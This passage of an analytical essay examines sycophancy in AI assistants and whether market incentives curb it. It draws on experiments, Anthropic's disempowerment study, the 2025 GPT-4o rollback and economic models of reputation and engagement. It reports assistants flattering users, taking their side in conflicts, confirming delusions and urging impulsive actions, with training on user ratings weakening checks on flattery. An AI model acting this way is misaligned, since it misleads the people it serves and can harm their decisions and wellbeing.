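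Conlon and Schwardmann then sent their participants' standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy had not increased significantly since 2024, and even if the slight upward trend were real, models would take about ten years to match the more sycophantic chatbot. The researchers consider these results consistent with companies having already settled on the amount of sycophancy that users like.

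That is reassuring only if the amount users like is also good for them. The experiment did not include a chatbot less sycophantic than the baseline, so it cannot show whether participants would have made better decisions with one or wanted to use it again. The market test also found a bias that every provider shares, and switching helps least when a bias is shared. Some of the 54 models agree with the user less than others do, but none gives equal weight to the other side.

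### Advice on personal conflicts

People respond differently when the advice concerns their own behaviour towards others. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

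These rates count only answers that clearly took a position, and the median model gave only 885 such answers to 3,027 general advice questions. It is also unclear which people a model should resemble. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, a reply to a critic, concedes that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

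The more important evidence comes from three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version had instructions to treat the participant's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as the opposite.

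The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored after agreement than after criticism. The trust scale runs from 0 to 7, and all the others run from 1 to 7.

| | First imagined-dispute experiment | Second imagined-dispute experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
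| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the real conflicts, people who heard agreement were about 25% more convinced that they had been right. They were 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour, and 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. When participants in the imagined disputes wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because the agreement that harms people also makes them want to use the model again.

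The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. The experiments recorded what people said they would do, but nobody checked whether they used the model again. The researchers also compared a model that took the user's side with one that took the other side. They tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as agreement. Without a neutral model or a group that received no advice, the experiments can't show how much of the gap arose because agreement made people surer of themselves and how much because criticism made them less sure.

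Another problem with the conversations about real conflicts is that the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. Some participants had probably behaved well, but the critical model condemned them anyway. People who preferred the agreeable model may therefore have been avoiding unfair criticism rather than honest advice. The imagined disputes are better evidence on this point because Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and participants still preferred to hear otherwise.

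### Whether users notice sycophancy

People can only choose against sycophancy if they recognise it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the agreeable model as objective about as often as the critical one. A Stanford University article (2026) suggests this is partly because models seldom tell users outright that they are right, and instead endorse them in neutral, academic language. One user asked whether they were wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

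Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not reduce its influence either. In the second imagined-dispute experiment, participants who were told that an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who were told that a person had, but it influenced them just as much.

Some users catch their assistants flattering them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes how people on a ChatGPT forum did this in the second half of 2025. Some noticed stock phrases of praise, and others asked several assistants the same question or reworded it to see whether the answer changed. One person using ChatGPT to plan a company proposed bad ideas on purpose, and it supported those too. The caterer could run the same test by asking about a menu price she knows is too low. But she would first have to suspect a problem, and complaints on a forum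 don't show how many other users have missed the flattery.

Users may also fail to notice the sycophancy that affects them most. Conlon and Schwardmann compared three aspects of sycophancy: how much a chatbot flattered people, how much it agreed with them, and what share of its arguments supported their leaning. The share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of how the conversation affected people's choices, and flattery was the worst. Complaints and cancellations might therefore persuade a provider to remove the flattery but leave the one-sided arguments in place.

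### Ratings of real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, rather than behavior in an experiment. Several of the findings are uncomfortable for Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked.

The researchers call a conversation disempowering to the extent that it makes a user's beliefs less accurate, leads her to value judgements that are not authentically her own, or leads her to act against her values. It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript whether any of this happened, so they measured the risk that it would, which they call disempowerment potential. A language model graded this risk in each conversation from none to severe.

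| Type of potential | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant supports a questionable belief | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks the assistant to judge right and wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

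The last two rates come from *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the research. Less severe cases are much more common. Sharma and colleagues analysed 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion, about 0.9% of the sample. They analysed between 7,000 and 8,000 for each of the other two types.

The risk varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. These grades are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of human judgements, but that is a lenient test when there are only four levels.

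Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then immediately regretted it and said the message did not sound like them. The researchers found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%. These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret an assistant's advice may never return to say so. Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret and kept believing them.

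Sharma and colleagues also looked at how users rated such conversations, using a separate collection from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs up more often than average. The Decoder notes that the pattern reversed in some cases.

These ratings compare conversations about different things, so they can't establish that users prefer to be disempowered. Someone who just got help with a painful breakup may be more likely to click thumbs up than a programmer whose code still fails, regardless of how good the advice was. Testing for that preference would require showing users two answers to the same question, one more disempowering than the other. Most users also never click either button, and those who do may not be typical.

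A high grade for potential also does not mean that the user was worse off. Many of these people had asked the assistant what to do or say, and some may have needed exactly that. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. But a thumbs up given before the user has sent the message cannot show how things turned out.

The researchers also tested how training might pass such preferences on to a model. They used a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like and can supply a reward signal for reinforcement learning. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the answer with greater potential for disempowerment higher.

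### Why the findings differ

Conlon and Schwardmann found that people did not want more sycophancy, while Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a sycophantic model. The results can be reconciled because the studies made different comparisons. In Cheng and colleagues' conversations about real conflicts, the agreeable model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, so the study compared condemnation with a fairly typical level of agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical level with a higher one. In both cases, people preferred the chatbot closer to what companies already sell.

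Neither experiment tested the range in between, where a good adviser would probably be. If the caterer shows a sensible friend her angry email to the supplier, he will say that he understands why she is annoyed, but that the contract allows the surcharge. He won't call the email perfect or tell her that she is a bad person. No participant could choose an assistant like this friend over a typical one.

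The subject of the advice probably also matters. Someone estimating a tax bill for a research study can earn money by being right and loses little by abandoning a first guess, whereas someone discussing a quarrel with her sister may have to accept that she behaved badly. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy could have stronger effects where identity or self-image is involved. They cite research by Rathje and co-authors on four divisive political issues, in which standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes but explicitly sycophantic ones sometimes did. The high rates that Sharma and colleagues found in conversations about relationships also fit this explanation.

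Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot had similar effects on moral tasks and other tasks, so the difference is not simply between moral and practical questions. But the tasks were decisions such as how much of $3 to give away, which few people would find as threatening as an accusation from a relative.

None of the studies followed users for long. Conversations in the economic experiment averaged about three minutes, those about real conflicts had eight rounds, and Sharma and colleagues graded each conversation separately. The effects over months are unclear. People might learn to discount an assistant's praise. The economic experiment hints at this, since the baseline chatbot did more to moderate the choices of people who used AI at least weekly, although these people may have differed in other ways too. But many small pushes in the same direction could also add up. *Position* argues that single-session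 tests miss harms such as growing dependence and beliefs that gradually harden. It also cites research in which people readily took personal advice from assistants, but their well-being did not improve.

### What a provider would do if it followed these choices

A provider that saw only the results of the economic experiment would keep sycophancy at its present level and spend its money on a better model. Its users would benefit, because the typical chatbot in the experiment already helped people make fewer mistakes than they made alone. This is good evidence against the critics' strongest claim, that competition drives assistants to flatter people more and more. A company can also misjudge what its users want and make its assistant too flattering, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

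Based on the experiments on personal conflicts, a provider would reject a model that condemns its users, perhaps rightly. But if it tested only that model and an agreeable one, it would not learn whether users would accept a model that is both candid and friendly. To find out, it would have to build one. If users liked it as much as the agreeable model, the provider could serve them better at no commercial cost. If they liked it less, user choice would favour the model that gives worse advice.

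The ratings of real conversations are more worrying, because a provider that trained its model to earn more approval might reward some answers that put users at risk. But severe cases are so rare that they hardly affect average approval. The provider could therefore try to prevent them without losing much approval, but it would have to look for them separately, and a company that watches only its average ratings would have no reason to do so.

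### Demand for an assistant that teaches

Evidence about sycophancy only partly applies to the caterer's question about her accounts. She did not say which answer she hoped for, so an assistant could recommend learning or delegating without flattering her. Evidence that people like agreement does not show whether they would choose an assistant that teaches them or declines to take over a task they would be better off learning.

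The closest evidence comes from another part of the economic experiment. Before each decision, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about that task or save the conversation for a later one. People more often wanted help with complex tasks and with tasks that had a correct answer. They also tended to ask for help on tasks where they later found the conversation more useful. This suggests people are fairly sensible about when to seek advice. But they always made the final decision themselves, and the experiment offered neither a chatbot that would do the task for them nor one that would teach them to do it alone.

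The research on real conversations covers people who delegate tasks to an assistant, but its definitions leave out most of the caterer's problem. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. Their example of a loss that doesn't count is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The caterer's loss might count if she needs to work through her own figures to notice that her wedding menus lose money. But a grader who saw only one month's receipts and a tidy set of accounts could not tell whether she does.

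*Position* calls on providers to let users choose between a concierge that does things for them, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. A provider that offered these roles could measure this demand directly by counting how many people chose the coach and how many kept it. But the timing of the choice would matter. The caterer might pick the coach on a quiet Sunday and go back to the concierge on a Friday night with forty receipts on the table, and neither choice necessarily reflects her genuine interests.

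A better test would randomly assign new business owners to an assistant that teaches them bookkeeping or one that does it for them. After a year, the researchers would show both groups how their skills, free time and profits compared, and ask which assistant they would choose if they could start again. A provider is well placed to run this test but has little commercial reason to, unless it expects the answer to affect what people buy.

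## Reputation, and the measures companies steer by

If the caterer finds out after two years that she should have learned to keep her own accounts, the provider may lose only one subscription. But if she tells other caterers, or a newspaper reports her story, the provider may also lose customers it never harmed. Reputation could therefore protect people who never notice how their assistant treats them, as long as somebody notices and the company then fixes what caused the harm.

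### When honesty pays

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep its promises if customers can punish it only by not buying again. They concluded that the firm must earn enough on its sales that cheating would lose it more in future profit than it gains now.

A simple version of this idea applies to assistants. Suppose a provider earns a margin of m a year by serving its users well, and could earn an extra g by serving them worse. Each year it serves them worse, the public finds out with probability d, and the provider then permanently loses a share λ of its business. The provider discounts future earnings by a factor δ, so if δ is 0.95, a dollar next year is worth 95 cents to it today.

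Serving users worse for one year brings in g. If the public finds out, the provider loses λm in every later year, which in today's money comes to

λm(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = δλm/(1 − δ)

The expected loss is d times this amount. Honesty pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, which means

d ≥ g(1 − δ)/(δλm)

The same threshold applies to a provider that plans to keep serving users worse until someone finds out, because it faces the same choice each year.

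With m = 10, g = 2, δ = 0.95 and λ = 0.5, the provider could raise its profit by a fifth, but it would risk losing 95 to gain 2. The threshold is therefore about 2%, so even a small chance of discovery is enough to keep the provider honest.

This helps the supporters' case, because the chance of discovering a visible error is far above 2%. Many millions of people use the same few models, and if a model starts getting invoice totals wrong, somebody will post about it within hours. Providers also have large future profits to protect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in November 2025. Most of that value depends on money the company has yet to earn, and a scandal that reduced the valuation by 1% would cost its owners $5 billion.

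Slow dependence is much harder to discover. The caterer cannot know how she would have fared if she had learned bookkeeping, and neither can a million other users in her position. A researcher would have to follow groups of people over time. Even if the results were published, λ might be small, because customers gain little by leaving if every rival takes on work just as readily. The dependence itself also makes leaving harder, since a caterer who has forgotten how to keep accounts cannot easily do without the assistant.

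The table shows how the threshold changes when g stays at 2. All the numbers are invented.

| | Margin m | Share lost λ | Discount factor δ | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 2% |
| Few customers leave | 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 21% |
| Thin margins | 2 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 11% |
| Impatient provider | 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10% |
| All three changes | 2 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 500% |

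No chance can exceed 100%, so reputation cannot keep the provider honest in the last row. The row with thin margins shows a problem with relying on competition and reputation together. Klein and Leffler concluded that firms generally need to charge more than they could in a perfectly competitive market, because a firm with no profit to lose has no reason to protect its reputation. Rivals give users alternatives, but if they also drive prices down to cost, they weaken the penalty for treating users badly.

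MacLeod surveyed research on how people enforce incomplete contracts and found that the efficiency of the repeat-purchase mechanism depends heavily on the kind of good or service. A provider could therefore have a strong reason to get invoice totals right but little reason to tell the caterer she ought to learn bookkeeping.

### Why falsehood might cost providers more

Reputation should work best for accuracy, and two writers made this case in March 2026. The philosopher Dan Williams, in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, described language models as a "technocratising" force. According to AI Productivity's *LLMs May Push Public Opinion Back Toward Expert Consensus*, he argued that social media gave more people a voice and broke up consensus, while language models concentrate influence around expert opinion and present it in a form people want to engage with. Three weeks later, Eric Levitz's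 Vox article *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) argued that AI companies, unlike social media companies, have an economic incentive to spread accurate information.

The reasoning is that a social network sells its users' attention to advertisers, so it earns money from a false post that keeps people scrolling. Readers who later discover the falsehood will probably blame whoever wrote the post. An AI provider, by contrast, sells useful answers that its own assistant generates. If the caterer follows a false answer about sales tax and is fined, she will blame the assistant and may stop paying for it.

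Levitz also points to evidence that language models converge on a common and largely accurate picture of the world, and that they have persuaded some users to give up conspiracy theories. The second finding especially supports his case, because an assistant designed only to please its users would agree with a conspiracy theorist. But neither finding shows that commercial incentives are the reason. Models may also resemble one another because their makers train them on much the same text, or because their makers care about the truth.

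Critics point to cases where chatbots have pleased users at the expense of their interests. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) contrasts Williams's thesis with an article on "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that people develop or deepen while talking to chatbots. Carrigan, in *How will generative AI firms seek to optimise their models*, sees GPT-4o's sycophancy as a sign of things to come. He warns that models could become dangerous if companies design their personalities to keep users talking. He thinks Anthropic trains Claude differently, but doubts whether it can keep doing so under commercial pressure. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, calls Williams's essay excellent but suspects that people will have to repair those systems.

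Assistants also still make many mistakes on some tasks. ChatGPT's search feature failed completely 57% of the time in a test of how well it retrieved news articles, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). The test included articles from publishers that had licensed their work to OpenAI, so paying for access had not solved the problem. The test covered only one feature on one kind of task, so it is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT gets an ordinary question wrong. It also doesn't refute the argument about incentives, since a company can badly want accuracy and not yet know how to achieve it. But it shows that a provider can sell an unreliable feature without its customers leaving.

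The accuracy argument has a gap even where assistants make no mistakes. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, most of the considerations a typical chatbot raised supported the user's existing leaning, and all of them could have been true. Similarly, an assistant can offer to take the caterer's receipts without telling her anything false, so the offer would not damage its reputation for accuracy.

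### The GPT-4o episode

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in 2025 shows reputation affecting how a company handles a fault that is only partly visible. That spring, engineers narrowed many candidate versions of an update to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, which OpenAI then tested on some of its users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

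HH also had to pass what the company calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

In its own, milder account, published on 2 May, OpenAI said that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI had good test scores and happy users, and released the model despite the unease of a few experts, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

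Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, considered this the biggest mistake of the affair. The AI newsletter Interconnects is more forgiving. It notes that odd models are common during development, and that testers who sense a problem often struggle to say what it is and begin to doubt themselves. OpenAI also had perhaps hundreds of other signals to consider. A manager might understandably trust the numbers over the testers.

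The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI said the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

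OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had reason to use these ratings, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, even though its written principles discourage it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

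Reputational pressure forced out the most obviously flattering version of the model, but hundreds of millions of people continued to use one with a milder form of the same fault. Four days after the release began, OpenAI had publicly admitted a mistake and was withdrawing the model. It went back to a version from late March, known as GG. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and those included GG. GG was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

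Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, and several families have since sued. The conversations may not have caused every crisis, and not all the cases date from the months when GG was the default. OpenAI had little idea of the scale because it was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of distress. It took months and a good deal of reporting to bring these cases together, compared with the two days users took to expose absurd praise for a cereal cafe.

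#### The safer model and the revolt

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the two models found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found that it responded significantly better in simulated crises, but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

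OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. Others said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Altman promised that Sunday to bring the model back and had announced its return by the following Tuesday, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports. He later said OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch, according to Roytburg's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (2025).

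Concern for its reputation had pushed OpenAI in opposite directions within four months. Users complained about too much flattery in April and too little warmth in August. The two groups were probably mostly different people. The April complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, many of whom treated the flattery as a joke, while those who protested in August had lost a model they felt close to.

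Some of them may have had good reasons. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, suggested socially isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. OpenAI could count the complaints and cancellations, but it could not learn from those counts which users GPT-4o had helped and which it had harmed.

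In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo of goals, which included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite four employees with access to the company's Slack as their source for this.

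The memo shows that OpenAI's leaders treated the safer model's lack of appeal as a commercial problem, only five months after they had resolved to be more critical of their metrics. It does not show that OpenAI met its daily-user goal by making ChatGPT more flattering, or that it tried to, since faster answers or better search can also attract daily users. In the same month as the memo, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. ChatGPT still missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

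#### Retirement

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) cited low demand, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this could be about 100,000 people. *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, puts it at possibly hundreds of thousands. Demand was low partly because OpenAI had made the model hard to reach. Only people who paid at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat.

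In internal meetings, OpenAI officials gave a reason that the company's announcement left out. They found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. Supporters of the incentive argument can fairly point out that OpenAI gave up a model that, as The Decoder notes, people inside the company credited with large increases in daily users. Critics can reply that OpenAI waited until almost nobody was using it. The timing fits both views, because by February OpenAI had little business to lose by making the safer choice.

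By then OpenAI had also given the protesters some of what they wanted. It said that their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a "friendly" style and adjust the assistant's warmth. This need not mean a return to sycophancy, since a warm assistant can still tell the caterer not to send her angry email. But a user who chooses more warmth may not notice if the assistant also becomes less candid.

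### How a well-meaning company can misread its users

OpenAI came to release HH by asking its users what they liked and giving them more of it, which required no wish to harm anyone. This fails the fourth condition, which requires the commercial response to reach the model's behaviour. A company may want people to trust it in ten years, and its owners may stand to gain from that trust, but it has to train the model on the data it has today. Users can give a thumbs-up within seconds, but any regret may come months later, and they can seldom say which answer caused it.

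In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) analyse a platform that cares only about its users' welfare and still harms them. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may be delighted or may have hoped that someone would take the bowl away, and the host cannot tell which from the nearly empty bowl.

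In their model, a user goes through a stream of items such as posts or videos. Her reflective self, which they call system 2, knows what she really wants. Her impulsive self, system 1, moves on to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it, and it acts before her reflective self can object. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to her reflective self, while she still wants more.
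- W is what she could have gained by doing something else in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that she still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks her impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

Her visit has two phases. In the first she gets what she came for, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v̄ − W from each. In the second she has had enough but carries on for as long as her impulsive self stays hooked, which lasts another p/(1 − p) items on average and costs her W each time. This gives

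average benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Her reflective self decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the average benefit would be negative. Suppose v̄ = 2 and W = 1.

| | p | q | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
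| Longest visits | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Past the limit | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

The platform can see how many items a user views but not how much she benefits. If it makes its content moreish enough, her visits grow from 5 items to 10 and her benefit falls to zero. If it instead offers content that stays interesting for longer, her visits also grow from 5 items to 10, but her benefit doubles. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only how moreish its content is, the setting that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with no benefit. If the content becomes any more moreish than that, she quits altogether, which may be why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

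Engagement sometimes tracks benefit to users. If items that leave people wanting more are also more valuable, engagement and benefit rise together up to a point, then diverge. A platform therefore has to find out what kind of content it has before it can decide how far to trust its engagement data.

The model fits a feed better than an assistant. The caterer who asks for an invoice gets it and leaves, with no impulse to stay. The model fits more closely when the assistant ends each reply by offering to do something else. If she pastes in her angry email, accepts an offer to review the supplier's old messages, and then accepts another to draft three more versions, she may still be there at one in the morning, and the company may take her long session as a sign that she is very satisfied.

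### Return visits as a measure

In August 2025, OpenAI played down time spent as a measure but kept return visits. A model by Kleinberg and colleagues provides some support for that choice. In it, the impulsive self controls how long a visit lasts, but only the reflective self decides to make one, so the decision to visit reveals more about what the user really wants than the visit's length does. They suggest that platforms look at how many people visit and how often. If visits get longer while fewer people come, the platform is probably appealing to impulse rather than giving users what they really want.

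But users returned to HH more often, which was one of the reasons OpenAI released it. The return rate should have exposed the problem but instead made HH look better, probably because an assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model did not hold. The model assumes that a user can accurately estimate how much a visit will benefit her. Someone who has just heard that her business plan is brilliant cannot do this, so even her reflective self wants to go back. The first condition therefore fails, and counting visits cannot correct that.

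Dependence causes a different problem. By the second year, the caterer returns each month because she can no longer keep her accounts without help. Returning would be sensible at that point even if she wished she had never started. The model leaves this out by assuming that what a user consumes today does not change what she will need tomorrow. Kleinberg and colleagues note that economists' models of addiction do include such effects.

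Return visits are a better measure than time spent for telling a useful product from one that merely holds people's attention. But return visits don't show whether people overrate a product or have come to need it.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users after each visit how worthwhile it was and compare the answers with the length of the visit. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop using. The platform could also ask users how much time they had meant to spend, or suggest a break and see who leaves, since a user who still wants something will carry on and one who was there only out of impulse will often go. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising regret, because people who never visit have nothing to regret.

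These methods would probably have caught some of the late-night conversations. They would do less for the caterer, who uses her assistant for four minutes a month and would rate all of that time as worthwhile. To get a useful answer from her, the provider would have to ask much later and tell her what she could have learned in the meantime.

### What providers have changed

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to the judgement of its expert testers, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before everyone else. These changes, together with OpenAI's earlier promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, address the actual mistake, and under the new rules the team that disliked HH could have stopped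 it.

The company has also begun to measure some harms directly. After releasing GPT-5, it analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that another 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions, which is one of the tests Kleinberg and colleagues recommend. The company could learn a good deal by recording which users stop when ChatGPT suggests a break.

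It is harder to say how much weight companies give these measures when they conflict with growth. OpenAI declared its "Code Orange" after making these promises, and in September 2026 its chief financial officer was still citing growth in messages. Anthropic has studied disempowerment in its users' conversations, but that research does not show how the company weighs the results against user approval. Conlon and Schwardmann found that sycophancy has been roughly level since 2024 but is present in every model, so the new tests may have stopped providers from repeating the worst of HH without changing how much sycophancy they regard as normal.

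Most of the new measures track flattery, distress or emotional attachment, because those are the harms that have embarrassed companies. No company has yet been embarrassed by evidence that its customers lost a skill, such as doing their own accounts. If a provider spent a year comparing an assistant that teaches users to do tasks with one that does the tasks for them, and found that users were glad to have been taught, it would have to decide whether to release the teaching version even though people would open it less often.

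## Flat monthly fees and the cost of heavy use

A provider that charges a flat monthly fee does not immediately lose revenue when people use its assistant less. The caterer's $20 a month covers ten messages or a thousand, but the provider pays for the computing each message uses. Supporters conclude that the provider has no reason to prolong her use. If she pastes in her angry email to the supplier and spends an hour going through old messages and redrafting, the provider earns nothing from that hour, whereas a social network could have shown her advertising throughout.

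This argument applies only to people who pay a flat fee. Such subscribers are a small minority of ChatGPT's users, and they provided about a sixth of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. The argument is also limited to one month at a time. A subscriber who finds more uses for an assistant may keep paying for longer, so the provider has to weigh the cost of serving her against the extra months of fees.

### What a subscriber is worth

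Let F be the monthly fee, c the cost of serving one session, u the number of sessions a month, and L(u) the number of months she stays subscribed. Over the whole subscription the provider earns

profit = (F − cu) · L(u)

Suppose F = $20, c = $0.10 and L(u) = 2 + 0.1u. Someone who never opens the assistant then cancels after two months, and every ten sessions a month keep a subscriber for one month longer. These numbers are only illustrative. Multiplied out, they give

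profit = 40 + 1.8u − 0.01u²

This peaks at 90 sessions a month, when she stays for 11 months and the provider earns $11 in each, or $121 in all.

Below the peak, the provider wants her to use the assistant more. At 50 sessions, one more session a month keeps her subscribed for an extra tenth of a month, which is worth about $1.50, and costs 10 cents in each of her seven months, or $0.70. At 130 sessions, the gain is only about $0.70 and the cost is $1.50. Past 200 sessions, she costs more to serve than she pays, so the provider would be better off without her.

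If L(u) = a + bu, the most profitable level of use is F/(2c) − a/(2b), so it rises as computing gets cheaper.

| Cost per session | Most profitable sessions a month | Months subscribed | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 0 | 2 | $40 |
| $0.20 | 40 | 6 | $72 |
| $0.10 | 90 | 11 | $121 |
| $0.05 | 190 | 21 | $221 |
| $0.02 | 490 | 51 | $520 |

The model is unrealistic in the bottom rows, because subscriptions don't keep getting longer in proportion to use. If no one stayed beyond 12 months, the peak could never pass 100 sessions. But at 2 cents a session, each extra monthly session would cost the provider only 24 cents over the year, so the provider would have little reason to discourage it.

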